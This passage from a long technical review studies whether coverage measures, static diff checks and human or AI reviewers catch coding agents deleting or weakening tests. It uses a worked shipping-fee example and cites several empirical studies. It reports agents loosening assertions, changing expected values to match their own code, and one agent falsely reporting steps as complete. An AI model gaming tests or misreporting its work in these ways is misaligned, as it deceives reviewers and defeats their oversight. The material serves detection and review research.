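Diff coverage misses the loss because the 12 lines are not in the diff. It would work better in another common situation, where an agent rewrites a function, finds that an old test now fails and deletes that test. The function's lines are then in the diff, so diff coverage will be low if no other test runs them.

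File coverage shows the loss here, but new code in the same file can hide it. By the inequality above, adding another 120 lines that tests run would hide the loss in this file. A line-by-line comparison avoids this problem by matching each unchanged line in the old version with the same line in the new one and listing those that used to run and no longer do. Hilton and colleagues studied such changes across 7,816 builds of 47 projects. They separated coverage of the changed lines from coverage of the rest, and changes in the percentage from changes in which lines ran.

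Recording coverage per test takes more time and storage, but it produces a full table of which tests run which lines, like the one for `shipping_fee`. A tool can then work out a test's unique coverage before anyone deletes it. The table also gives a hint about edit B, since the number of tests that run `return 0` falls from two to one. Whether that matters depends on what T2 checked that T3 does not, which the table doesn't show. Edits C and D don't change the table at all.

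### Coverage of agents' own changes

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) started with 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents and measured coverage for the merged ones they could build and run, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. Where a pull request changed tests, they ran the test suite on its final version, then reversed only the changes to test files and ran the suite again. The program is identical in both runs, so any stable difference in coverage comes from the tests.

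They calculated diff coverage from these runs. If the tests run a of the added executable lines and miss b,

diff coverage = a / (a + b)

and the contribution of the agent's test changes is diff coverage with them minus diff coverage without them. A negative value would mean that the test changes took coverage away from the new code.

On average, the pull requests with test changes added coverage. Diff coverage rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in the 64 Java pull requests and from 24.8% to 34.5% in the 605 Python ones. Across the categories of work in both languages, it fell only in Python pull requests labelled as test work, from 25.7% to 23.5%. There were only 36 of these, so the fall could easily be chance.

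Averages can hide individual losses, however. Diff coverage rose in 35.9% of these Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones, but Dipongkor and colleagues don't report how many of the rest fell and how many stayed level. Their measure also includes only added lines, so it would miss the 12 lines in the example above. Comparing the same two runs over every line of the program would catch them.

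#### How little the existing tests run

Existing tests, without the agent's additions, ran 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. When no existing test runs the changed lines, an agent can delete any number of existing tests without lowering diff coverage.

Error handling is the least tested part of the agents' code. Even counting the agents' own tests, 86.0% of the new lines in Java's `try` and `catch` blocks (only 43 lines in total) and 81.0% of the equivalent lines in Python were not run by any test. Coverage catches edit A because the error in `shipping_fee` has its own line and a test that runs it, but much agent-written code never had such a test to lose.

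#### The 82 deleted tests

Dipongkor and colleagues also report that agents deleted 82 tests and added 31, but they counted only Java pull requests that changed tests without raising diff coverage. They also excluded pull requests whose changed lines were already fully covered by existing tests. Of the 64 pull requests, 41 had no coverage gain. The paper gives the excluded share as 42.2%, which leaves 14 pull requests if that is a share of all 64, or about 24 if it is a share of the 41.

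The 82 to 31 ratio doesn't show that agents generally delete more tests than they add. With so few pull requests, one large clean-up could account for most of the deletions. The selection also favours deletion, because a pull request that adds useful tests for its own code tends to gain coverage and is then excluded. The paper doesn't report whether the code the deleted tests covered still existed. The much larger comparison by Milanese and colleagues found that agents deleted tests less often than developers did.

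### Stricter kinds of coverage

Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision instead of lines. It matters most for an `if` with no `else`. Suppose a function sets `fee = 5`, then has `if member:` on one line and `fee = 0` on the next. A test with a member runs every line, so deleting the only test with a non-member doesn't change line coverage. Branch coverage falls because no remaining test makes the condition false.

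Decision coverage doesn't detect edit B, because T1, T3 and T4 still produce all four outcomes of the function's two decisions. A stricter measure, modified condition coverage, does detect it. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) describes this measure as requiring 2^n test cases for a decision with n conditions, one for each combination of true and false. The first decision in `shipping_fee` has one condition and the second has two, so there are 2 + 4 = 6 combinations. The original suite covers five, missing only a member whose total is at least 50. Without T2, no test covers a non-member with such a total, and the score drops from 5/6 to 4/6.

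Few projects use this measure, although a close relative of it is standard for the most critical aircraft software. The measure also misses some changes to test values. If someone changed T2's total from 50 to 5,000, `total >= 50` would still be true and every combination would still occur. But all the tests would then pass even if a programmer mistakenly raised the threshold to 60.

#### Checked coverage

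Every measure so far counts code that runs, whether or not a test checks its result. Checked coverage counts a line only if it influences a value that an assertion checks. To compute it, a tool starts from that value and traces backwards through the run, keeping the lines that produced the value and the decisions that led to those lines.

In the original shipping suite, all five lines count as checked, provided the tool treats T1's expected error as an assertion. If someone removes T4's assertion and leaves only the call, `return 5` no longer affects any check, so checked coverage falls to 4/5 while ordinary coverage stays at 5/5. Milanese and colleagues counted this kind of weakening when they looked for tests that had lost every assertion.

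Checked coverage still misses edit C. T4 now asserts only that the fee is not `None`, but the fee still comes from `return 5`, so that line influences the assertion. It misses edit D for the same reason. Checked coverage distinguishes an assertion from no assertion, but it distinguishes a strict assertion from a lax one only if the lax one depends on fewer lines.

How much of the code a test executes is also checked depends on the kind of test. Teamscale reports that unit tests, which run one or a few methods, check most of the methods they execute. System tests varied much more, and in the worst case the suite had a 28.5% chance of detecting a bug. A pull request that replaces unit tests with system tests could therefore leave coverage unchanged even though the new tests check far less.

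### Settings and unstable runs

Changing what the tool counts can also change the percentage. Most tools accept a list of files to leave out, such as generated code. If the project above excludes a file in which tests run 250 of the 500 executable lines, its coverage rises from 80.00% to 80.77% without any new tests. A reviewer can see the configuration change in the diff, but not in the coverage figure.

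*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) found that the Java tool JMockit automatically left out of its calculation any class that no test covered. With such a tool, deleting all the tests for a class can raise coverage. Suppose a class has 100 executable lines, and its own tests cover 60 of them while no other tests run any. Deleting those tests could take the project from 16,000 of 20,000 lines covered (80%) to 15,940 of 19,900 (80.10%).

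Counting test files as part of the program also distorts coverage. Nearly every line of a test file runs when the tests run, so new test code counts as covered code. With 5,000 lines of tests included, the project's coverage is 84%, and adding 75 lines of tests that check nothing offsets 12 program lines that the tests no longer run. Deleting a test would lower the figure even if the test were wholly redundant. Dipongkor and colleagues avoided this by excluding test files, which they identified by folder and name.

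Finally, coverage can change even when the code and tests stay the same. Some lines run only if a network call times out, two processes collide or a random input takes a rare value. Gopinath and colleagues ran each coverage measurement ten times and took the average. In 20,000 lines of code, 12 lines that run only sometimes can produce a false loss of 0.06 percentage points, or hide a real loss of that size. Keeping the results for each line is better for finding lost tests than averaging the totals. A line that ran in all ten runs before a change and in none after it has probably lost its test.

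### Does coverage predict whether tests catch faults?

A drop in coverage shows which code the tests no longer run. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the coverage percentage also predicts how many faults a test suite will catch, so a steady percentage may not mean that the tests are as effective as before.

Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed twelve other studies, eight of which had found some link that did not depend on the number of tests. Most of those studies used small programs. Their own study took five large Java projects and drew 31,000 random suites from the projects' existing tests, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants that it killed. (Mutants are copies of the program with one small deliberate fault each, and a suite kills one if a test fails on it.)

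Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants when size was ignored. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the suites in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was between 0.81 and 0.95 for statement coverage. It was much lower among suites of equal size. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps find under-tested code but should not be used as a quality target.

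Gopinath and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion at the same conference. They studied over 200 projects, using each project's existing test suite. Statement coverage explained 94% of the variation in mutants killed, and adding project size or complexity to the model did not help. The 94% is probably too high, because they forced the fitted line through zero, which usually inflates that statistic. The rank correlation, which this doesn't affect, is still high at 0.82. But they compared different projects, some barely tested and others tested thoroughly, whereas the other study compared random subsets of a single project's tests.

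Studies of real bugs haven't settled how strongly coverage is related to test effectiveness. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises two of them. Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in one large system and a strong one in another. Chekam and colleagues found that fault detection rose significantly only once coverage was high. Inozemtseva and Holmes had acknowledged that possibility, because their random suites rarely reached very high coverage.

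#### The argument about suite size

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (2020), Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues, a group that includes people from both sides, re-examined the methods and objected to holding test suite size fixed. Developers write tests for particular behaviour, not to reach a set number, and both size and coverage grow as a result. Fixing size therefore removes much of the variation in coverage, which must weaken the remaining correlation between coverage and fault detection.

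They also identify a statistical trap in studies that ask whether a suite catches one particular fault. The answer is yes or no, and a correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a continuous score cannot reach 1. If a share p of the suites catch the fault and the score is normally distributed, the maximum is

r_max = exp(−z² / 2) / √(2π p (1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites catch the fault and 0.58 when a tenth or nine tenths do. In one case, 23 of 6,068 tests could detect the fault. A random tenth of the tests would include at least one of them 91% of the time, so even a perfect relationship would look moderate at best. This point applies to a later study of mutants and real faults by Papadakis and colleagues. It doesn't directly undermine Inozemtseva and Holmes, who correlated coverage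 with a share of mutants and not with a yes or no.

Chen and colleagues then made a fairer comparison on 231 real faults in Java projects. They built test suites by picking tests at random and keeping only those that raised coverage, and compared them with purely random suites of the same size. The suites chosen for coverage caught more faults. So coverage carries some information beyond the number of tests, and it is wrong to read the 2014 result in the strong sense that coverage is only a proxy for size.

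#### Tests written by language models

The newest evidence is *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, July 2026), in which 11 language models wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected method and failed on the faulty one. Some models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 13 settings to compare.

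When the models worked from the corrected code, settings with higher average coverage detected more bugs. The correlation was 0.86 for branch coverage and 0.62 for statement coverage, but these figures are based on only 13 data points. Among suites from a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. The number of tests made little difference in either comparison, perhaps because each suite was written for one method and its size reflected what that method needed.

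The weak result is more relevant to judging a pull request. A reviewer wants to know whether one agent's tests for one change are good, and can't determine that from a correlation that only helps to rank models.

The correlation was weak in every comparison when the models had worked from the faulty code. In one case, a method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same contents, but the faulty version returned false when they were stored as different types. The model wrote a test that expected false, so the test runs the faulty line and passes because of the fault. An agent that writes a bug and then writes tests from its own code can likewise produce tests that have full coverage but pass because of the bug.

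Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments comes closer than these correlations to measuring what happens when someone deletes tests from a working suite. For each of the 231 faults, they took a suite that detected the fault and cut it down to a smaller suite with the same coverage. The smaller suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect the faults. When they instead cut suites down to ones that killed the same mutants, most kept that ability. The coverage-based cuts are close to a worst case, since they remove nearly every test that can be deleted without lowering coverage. An agent that deletes one or two tests would usually do much less damage.

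## What can automatic checks find in the test diff?

Edits B, C and D leave line coverage of `shipping_fee` at 5/5, but each changes the text of a test file. A program can compare the test files before and after a pull request and list what was removed or changed. This is a static check, meaning it reads the code without running it, so it works even on projects that won't build. Milanese and colleagues got only 150 of their 391 repositories to build automatically, while their static analysis handled 98.5% of the pull requests that changed tests.

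### How a static check works

The check should compare the last version before the merge with the version the merge produced, as Milanese and colleagues do. If it starts from the version that existed when the pull request was opened, it will attribute to the pull request any test changes that other developers made in the meantime.

Next, the check finds the test files. Milanese and colleagues count a file as test code if it is in a standard test folder, or if it meets two of three conditions: its path looks like that of a test, it imports a testing library, or it contains keywords typical of tests. They looked only at Java files. A check meant to catch weakened tests should also include snapshot files and the test runner's settings.

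A parser turns each version of a test file into a tree of functions, calls and values, leaving out comments and spacing. The check uses this tree to list every test and record its skip markers, assertions, expected values and mocks, which stay the same if the file is only reformatted.

The check matches the two lists by pairing tests that have the same name and parameters. For tests left over, Milanese and colleagues use RefactoringMiner, a tool that recognises renamed or moved code. A test that still has no match counts as deleted if it is in the old version and as added if it is in the new one.

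The check can now compare the old and new versions of each test. Milanese and colleagues count an assertion as removed if its code no longer occurs in the test, and as added if it didn't occur before. A changed expected value therefore counts as one removal and one addition. To report it as a changed value, the check has to match the two assertions, for instance by their shared call to `shipping_fee(49, False)`.

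Milanese and colleagues also look for tests that have lost their oracle altogether. Let a be the number of assertions in a test and v the number of checks that a mock received a call, and let e be 1 if the test declares that it expects an error and 0 if not. The test has lost its oracle if

a + v + e > 0 before the change and a + v + e = 0 after it

A check for new mocks is more useful if it reports what each mock replaces. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* found that agents added mocks in more than a third of their commits that touched tests, so flagging every new mock would produce too many alarms. A mock of the payment service in a checkout test is routine, but one that replaces `shipping_fee` in a test of delivery charges is suspicious.

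The check also has to read code outside the test functions. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) analysed 11,640 edits to test code by 18 models working on real bug reports. Of these edits, 74.8% added or changed a test function, 15.1% changed helper functions or shared set-up code, and 10.1% touched only import lines. Suppose T2, T3 and T4 all pass their results to a helper, `check_fee`, which contains the only assertion. Loosening that assertion weakens all three tests without changing their text. To catch such cases, Milanese and colleagues count a test as modified if a change to a helper in the same class alters what the test calls or asserts.

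### Comparing the tests that run

A test can remain unchanged in its file but never run, because test runners select tests by rules. For example, Python's pytest normally runs only functions whose names begin with `test`. T4 would meet this rule if it were a function called `test_below_threshold`.

| Change | What the test files show | What the run shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone renames T4 to `below_threshold` | One renamed test | T4 is missing |
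| Someone adds another `test_below_threshold` further down the file | One added test, none removed | The same four names as before |
| Someone deletes one row from a table of inputs that a single test works through | One edited test | One case fewer |
| Someone changes the runner's settings to leave out the shipping tests | No change | All four tests are missing |

The second row is the hardest case to detect. In Python, a later function replaces an earlier one with the same name, so T4 no longer runs, but the list of test names from the run is the same as before. A check can detect the loss only by comparing the tests defined in the file with those that ran, because the file has five and the run has four.

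Milanese and colleagues made a similar comparison to clean their data. For the coverage figures that depended on it, they excluded any pull request if more than 10% of the tests it added, changed or deleted were missing from the run where they should have appeared. They also excluded it if a test appeared in only one of the two runs and the static analysis found no edit to explain that. They treated these cases as faulty records, but a reviewer checking an agent's work needs to know when a test disappears from the run without an edit to explain it.

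The check should record each test's outcome as well as its name, because a skipped test usually still appears in the runner's list. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026), a study of agents' reluctance to delete code, strictly filtered the tests generated for its experiments, discarding any that the runner skipped or failed to collect and any that stopped with an error. A pull request check can be less strict and report every test that passed before the change but doesn't run to completion after it. The runs before and after the change must use the same machine set-up, since some tests are meant to be skipped on certain systems.

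Comparing test runs doesn't expose edits C and D. T4 still runs under its old name and still passes, so only the diff shows that its assertion changed.

### What the check reports for edits A to D

| Edit | What the check reports | An innocent reason for the same edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | T1 deleted, and with it the check for an error | The order form now rejects negative totals and has its own tests |
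| B | T2 deleted | A test in another file already tries every total from 45 to 55 |
| C | In T4, `== 5` removed and `is not None` added | The fee will soon come from a courier's price list that changes daily |
| D | In T4, expected value changed from 5 to 4, in a pull request that also changes the program | The shop has cut its delivery fee |

The check finds all four edits but doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. It could also report that `shipping_fee` still exists after edits A and B, which rules out the most common excuse for deleting a test, that the code it tested was removed. For edit D, it could report that the program and the expected value changed together, but a correct price cut would also change both.

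Human developers also make edits like D. *Back to the Future!* (2023) examined how the developers of 16 systems changed the tests that had exposed bugs. Apart from adding tests, they mostly improved assertions or updated tests to fit the changed program. In one case, a bug fix improved how the program computed hashes, and the developers changed the test's expected output to match the new output.

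### False alarms

Moving and renaming tests causes many false alarms. *The Co-Evolution of Test Maintenance and Code Maintenance* (2017) cites earlier work suggesting that many tests that appear to be deleted and added were really moved or renamed. By default, Git treats a deleted file and a new one as a rename if they are at least 50% similar. If an agent splits one long test file into three, all three may fall below that threshold, and a check that relies on Git alone will then report a deleted file. Matching individual tests instead of whole files usually solves this, unless the agent also rewrites the tests.

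The number of tests can fall without any loss. Programmers often merge near-identical tests into one that runs once for each row in a table of inputs. Merging T2, T3 and T4 this way takes the file from four tests to two, but a runner that lists each row separately still reports four cases.

Assertions that move into a helper look like lost assertions. When Milanese and colleagues looked for lost oracles, they counted only assertions in the test body. Their analysis can follow calls to helpers in the same class, but many projects keep shared helpers in a separate file. Following calls across files would be more thorough but slower, and it is sometimes impossible in languages such as Python, where it may not be clear which function a name refers to until the program runs.

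When a project removes a feature, the feature's tests should go too. *The Co-Evolution of Test Maintenance and Code Maintenance* also cites a study by Marsavina and colleagues, who found that developers who delete a class tend to delete its test class as well. The check can recognise many of these cases by looking up whether the functions the deleted test called still exist.

### Misses

A test can keep an assertion of the same form and lose nearly all its force. Suppose someone changes T4 to this:

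```python
assert shipping_fee(49, False) == shipping_fee(49, False)
```

The test still has one equality assertion, and the check reports that its expected value changed. But the assertion can hardly ever fail, because it compares the function with itself. A check could have a rule for this pattern, but there are too many others to list. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a numerical library, describes a new test that calls a function and asserts only that the result has a certain type. The benchmark relies on a language model to find such tests.

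Checks on the test diff cannot find stale tests, because tests that nobody edits do not appear in the diff. In the jsoup case that Shang and colleagues describe, none of the agents updated `unwrap()`, not even the one that ran the whole suite and repaired every broken test.

A check could list every unedited test that calls a changed function. When the shop raises its free-delivery threshold to 60 and someone updates T2, the list contains T1, T3 and T4, but only T4 is stale. In a large project, most of the listed tests would need no change, and reviewers would soon stop reading the list.

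### A tampering screen on 504 agent steps

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran a simple version of such a check on agents doing ordinary tasks. Dhuri was mainly testing whether a one-page file of rules controls what coding agents do. Four agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked on up to 20 small web applications, each with a three-step task. They had the rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file.

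The agents edited test files in 445 of the 504 valid steps (88%). Because the tasks asked for new tests, flagging every edited test file would have been uninformative. Dhuri screened for three narrower signs: an assertion line removed from an existing test file, an added skip marker, and a final version that passed its own tests but failed the project's original tests.

The screen flagged 45 steps, about one in ten of those that edited tests. Each of the 45 steps removed at least one assertion line, for a total of 101. The other two signs never occurred.

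| Agent | Steps with edited test files | Steps where the screen fired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 177 | 15 |
| Codex CLI | 108 | 12 |
| Gemini CLI | 107 | 13 |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek) | 53 | 5 |

The screen flagged slightly more steps with the rules file (19) than with no file (14) or the neutral file (12), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Dhuri doesn't report reading the 45 hits, so they can't be counted as 45 cases of tampering. The study's manual review covered the agents' messages and 31 separate warnings about bugs in the program, all of which were false alarms. Some of the removed lines may have been rewritten rather than deleted, as in edit D. And since the second and third steps build on the first, the agent may have written some of the removed assertions itself in an earlier step. The diffs are public, so someone could check the hits by hand in an afternoon.

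The clean result on the third sign shows that no agent got its own tests to pass by removing a starting test that its program failed, but the removals may still have weakened the test suites. Edits A, B and C weaken the suite without changing the program, so the original tests still pass and the sign is absent. Only edit D would trigger it, and D may be a correct price change.

The agents also had little reason to tamper. With no rules file, they passed 98.2% of the hidden tests on average by the final step. The experiments with impossible tests put far more pressure on agents than this one did.

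The screen doesn't check for the worst kind of failure in the study. With the rules file in place, Codex CLI reported 11 of its 36 steps as complete although more than half of the hidden tests failed. It had applied a rule about repeated requests to parts of the program where the task didn't require it, and the tests it wrote passed. In one of these steps it reported, "Existing tests and tests/conftest.py remain unchanged."

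### Do agents' test changes contain assertions?

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, applied pattern matching on a much larger scale. They took 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in 2,807 GitHub projects and combined each pull request's changes to each test file into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches. They searched the lines each patch added for the assertion forms of common testing tools and sorted the patches into eight categories.

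Five of the categories count as weak. A patch is weak if its added lines contain no assertion, or if they only check that something exists, that a condition is true (with no value compared), that a mock received a call, or that the output matches a snapshot. The three strong categories cover comparisons with a value, checks for a particular error, type or element, and combinations of these. By this count, 80.2% of the patches were weak.

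The pattern matching seems adequate. Two of the researchers sorted 384 patches by hand with good agreement (a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program's category matched theirs for 86.7% of the patches. Even if every mismatch were a strong patch wrongly labeled weak, roughly two thirds of all patches would still be weak.

The trouble lies in what a weak patch means. These are the categories that changes to the shipping tests would get:

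| Change | Assertions among the added lines | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit A or B | None, since the edit only deletes lines | Weak |
| Edit C | `is not None` | Weak |
| Edit D | `== 4` | Strong |
| Someone corrects an import line | None | Weak |

A patch that corrects an import in a file with fifty good assertions counts as weak, and edit D counts as strong even if the new price is wrong. Files of helper functions in a test folder also count as weak if they contain no assertions of their own. Banik and colleagues joined the patches from successive commits, so an assertion that an agent added and later removed within the same pull request still counts. This smaller error can make a patch look stronger than it is.

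The 80.2% therefore can't mean that four fifths of agents' tests check nothing. Milanese and colleagues examined whole test methods instead of added lines and found that tests added with an agent's help had an explicit check more often than developers' tests did (odds ratio 1.71).

Banik and colleagues are aware of this problem and rely mostly on newly created files, where the patch contains the whole file. The share of strong patches in these files ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Some of the weak patches will be helper files, but such a wide gap probably reflects a real difference in how the agents wrote tests. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests, so its results strongly affect the overall figure. The data end in July 2025, and current agents may behave differently.

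#### Assertions, merging and review

Pull requests that combined several kinds of strong assertion were merged less often than those with only weak patches (59.7% against 72.6%). They also added 4.2 times as much code and came from projects with 3.8 times as many stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). Part of the size difference comes from the method, because each pull request gets the category of its best test file, so one with more test files has more chances to score well.

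Banik and colleagues found the opposite after adjusting for the agent, size, popularity, kind of task and programming language. Pull requests with strong assertions had 1.28 times the odds of being merged. If a pull request without them had a 70% chance of being merged, a similar one with them would have about a 75% chance. The pattern also holds within single agents. For Claude Code, 62% of the pull requests with several kinds of strong assertion were merged, compared with 52% of the weak ones.

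Banik and colleagues write that strong assertions "significantly increase the likelihood of merge", but their data don't establish that the assertions are the cause. If an agent or the developer directing it is careful with assertions, they are probably careful with the program too, and reviewers may be responding to the quality of the program.

Pull requests with several kinds of strong assertion also received 2.4 times as many reviews and comments as the weak ones. The ratio was 1.7 among small pull requests and 2.5 among large ones, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. It is unclear whether the assertions or the reviews came first, because the patches include changes made after review began. Reviewers may have asked for some of the assertions.

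### The same dataset with the opposite headline

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same collection of agents' pull requests, called AIDev. It classed 85.4% of agents' assertions as strong, compared with 88.1% of developers'. The study covers 179,732 Python test files from agents' pull requests and 24,941 from developers'.

Much of the contrast with Banik and colleagues comes from what each study counts. Suppose eight of ten test files have no assertions and the other two have ten each, and 17 of those 20 assertions are strong. Then 80% of the files are weak, even though 85% of the assertions are strong. Counting only assertions leaves out the tests that have none.

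The comparison with developers also fails because the analysis program looked for calls to named assertion methods such as `assertEquals` and didn't recognise the plain `assert` statements that developers write when they use pytest, as in T4. It found assertions in only 1,730 of the developers' files (7%) and 29,353 of the agents' files (16%). Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison, although their abstract still reports a slight advantage for developers.

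They also read each file in full, as it stood at the end of the pull request, so if an agent added one test to a file that developers had written over years, every assertion in the file counted as the agent's. Banik and colleagues have the opposite problem because they ignore everything that was already in the file.

A small detail in such a program can produce a false finding. The study reports that neither agents nor developers ever tested a negative input (0.0% in both groups) and calls this a blind spot. But the program searched for the constant -1, which Python's parser stores as a minus sign applied to the number 1, so the search could never match. The same search would have missed T1, which uses a total of -1.

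Even with these errors fixed, both studies would still classify assertions by their form. In *SWE Atlas*, GPT-5.4 wrote three assertions about the mail-handling function. All three were equality checks, which both studies would class as strong, but they passed on a version of the function that did nothing.

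## Do human and AI reviewers notice weakened tests?

A static check can show that T4 now expects 4 instead of 5, but not whether 4 is right. A reviewer can determine that by finding out what the task was. No published experiment seems to have measured how often reviewers catch weakened tests planted in pull requests. The existing evidence is less direct and covers how people review tests in general, who looks at agents' pull requests, and how well AI reviewers find other kinds of faults.

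### What would settle edit D

Edit D changed the fee in the program and the expected value in T4, both from 5 to 4. The reviewer has to find out whether anyone decided to cut the fee.

| Question | Where to look | Supports the change | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did the task ask for? | The ticket that started the work | "Cut standard delivery to 4" | "Make `shipping_fee` faster" |
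| What does the shop charge? | The published price list | 4 | 5 |
| Why did T4 expect 5? | The commit that added T4 | It was the price at the time | A contract with the courier fixes the fee at 5 |
| Why did T4 change? | The agent's log | The task gave a new fee, so T4 needed updating | The agent rewrote the function, T4 failed, and the agent changed T4 to match |

The reviewer can usually settle this by reading the ticket. If the ticket is vague, such as "tidy up the shipping code", and doesn't mention the fee, the reviewer should ask whoever set the task instead of guessing.

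The pull request's description is weaker evidence of intent because the agent often writes it. "Lowers the standard fee to 4 and updates the test" describes edit D accurately whether or not anyone wanted a lower fee. To find out, the reviewer needs a document that existed before the agent started, or a person who knows what the fee should be.

Judging edits A and B depends less on knowing what anyone intended. For edit A, the reviewer can check whether every call to `shipping_fee` goes through the order form that rejects negative totals. For edit B, they can open the other test file and check whether it tests every total from 45 to 55.

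With edit C, a reviewer can also judge whether the new assertion is looser than it needs to be. If the fee will soon come from a courier's price list, T4 can no longer check for exactly 5, but it could still check that the fee is between 3 and 12. Accepting anything except `None` is far looser than the task requires.

All of this takes time, and it only happens if the reviewer looks at the test.

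### How people review tests

*When Testing Meets Code Review* (2018), the first large study of the subject, predates coding agents. Spadini, Aniche and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 code reviews from three open-source projects (Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt) and interviewed 12 developers. According to Sun, Wu and colleagues in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026), the study found that test files were no less prone to defects than program files. Yet reviewers discussed test files significantly less, especially when a change contained both.

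When reviewers did comment on tests, they raised relevant points, including untested paths, poor assertions and the use of mocks. But the developers interviewed found tests hard to review. They lacked context, and their tools made moving between a test and the code it tests awkward, so they often downloaded the change and examined it on their own machines. Some mentioned time pressure and managers who didn't reward careful test review.

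*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on the order in which reviewers read tests and program code. Developers who read the tests first found more of the defects in the test code and about the same share of those in the program, but they reported fewer maintainability problems in the program.

Reading order might well matter for edit D. A reviewer who starts with the program sees a fee of 4, then finds a test that expects 4, so the test seems to confirm the program. A reviewer who starts with T4 sees that the expected value has changed and has a reason to ask why. The experiment didn't measure this effect for edit D, so this is a guess.

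Sun and colleagues repeated the 2018 analysis on pull requests from six large GitHub projects, including pandas, TensorFlow and Visual Studio Code. Reviewers wrote fewer comments than in the original study but split them more evenly between test code and program code. They still tended to comment on program code first, and this depended largely on how much of it had changed.

When the projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other checks automatically on each pull request, reviewers' attention shifted sharply from tests to the program. For pull requests involving tests, the median probability of review and the median density of comments both fell to zero. The remaining comments on tests dealt with defects less often.

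The six projects differed a lot, and other things may have changed at the same time, so the service may not be the whole cause. The projects adopted it between August 2019 and August 2023, before coding agents were opening pull requests in large numbers. Sun and colleagues therefore warn against blaming AI tools alone for changes in how people review. If a passing test run does reassure reviewers, it would also reassure them when a test has been weakened, because the weakened test still passes.

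### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines the review records of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, which Banik and colleagues also studied. All of them come from projects with at least 100 stars. The paper also compares agents' and developers' pull requests within the same projects.

| Review on record | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | Developers' pull requests, shared projects |
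| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

Across all the projects, people left a recorded review on fewer than one in six agent-written pull requests. Other agents were the only reviewers on 59% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review. Within the same projects, however, people took part in reviews about equally often whether an agent or a developer had written the code. The low overall rate may therefore reflect the kinds of projects that use agents heavily more than how people treat agents' work.

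The records also miss some reviews. When a maintainer reads a change and merges it without commenting, Duma and colleagues count the change as unreviewed.

Timing suggests that this happens often. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) studied the same pull requests, most of which came from Codex. Half of the closed Codex pull requests that touched tests closed within about 36 seconds of opening, although their median size was 133 changed lines. That is too little time to read a change of that size, so either the developer had read the code before opening the pull request or nobody read it.

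#### The person who ran the agent

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) checked in *On Autopilot?* whether anyone other than the author or an AI bot had commented on or reviewed a pull request. They added a large set of developers' pull requests from the same projects and period.

| Who opened the merged pull request | Number | No feedback from another person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent, under its own account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
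| A developer working with an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% |
| A developer, with no agent on record | 140,042 | 19.8% |

The jump from 1.7% to 79.0% probably comes largely from the counting method. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account, the developer who asked for the work counts as someone other than the author. If the developer opens it, they count as the author, and their checking isn't counted.

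The comparison between the two groups of developers is fairer because neither figure counts the author's own comments. A second person left feedback on about 80% of the merged pull requests that developers made without an agent and 21% of those they made with one. For the other 79% of pull requests made with an agent, as far as the record shows, the only person who could have noticed a weakened test was the developer running the agent. The share without outside feedback was highest, at 87%, when that developer had written none of the project's existing code and so was less likely to know why an old test expects a particular value.

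Gao and colleagues suggest that developers may give agents the easy jobs, which need less review. They didn't check what the jobs were.

#### What the comments are about

Agents wrote 72% of the 39,122 review comments that Duma and colleagues collected on agent-written pull requests. Of the 11,118 that people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, and 7% were commands to other automated tools. The remaining 65% were classified as human review, which included both detailed criticism of the code and comments like "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks". In projects with both agents' and developers' pull requests, human review made up 66% of people's comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 94% on developers'.

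A comment counted as steering the agent can still be serious review. For example, a reviewer would have to read the diff to write "Restore the deleted test." Neither Duma nor Gao and their colleagues report how many comments were about tests, so the figures show who took part in review but not whether anyone examined the assertions.

#### Tests and the decision to merge
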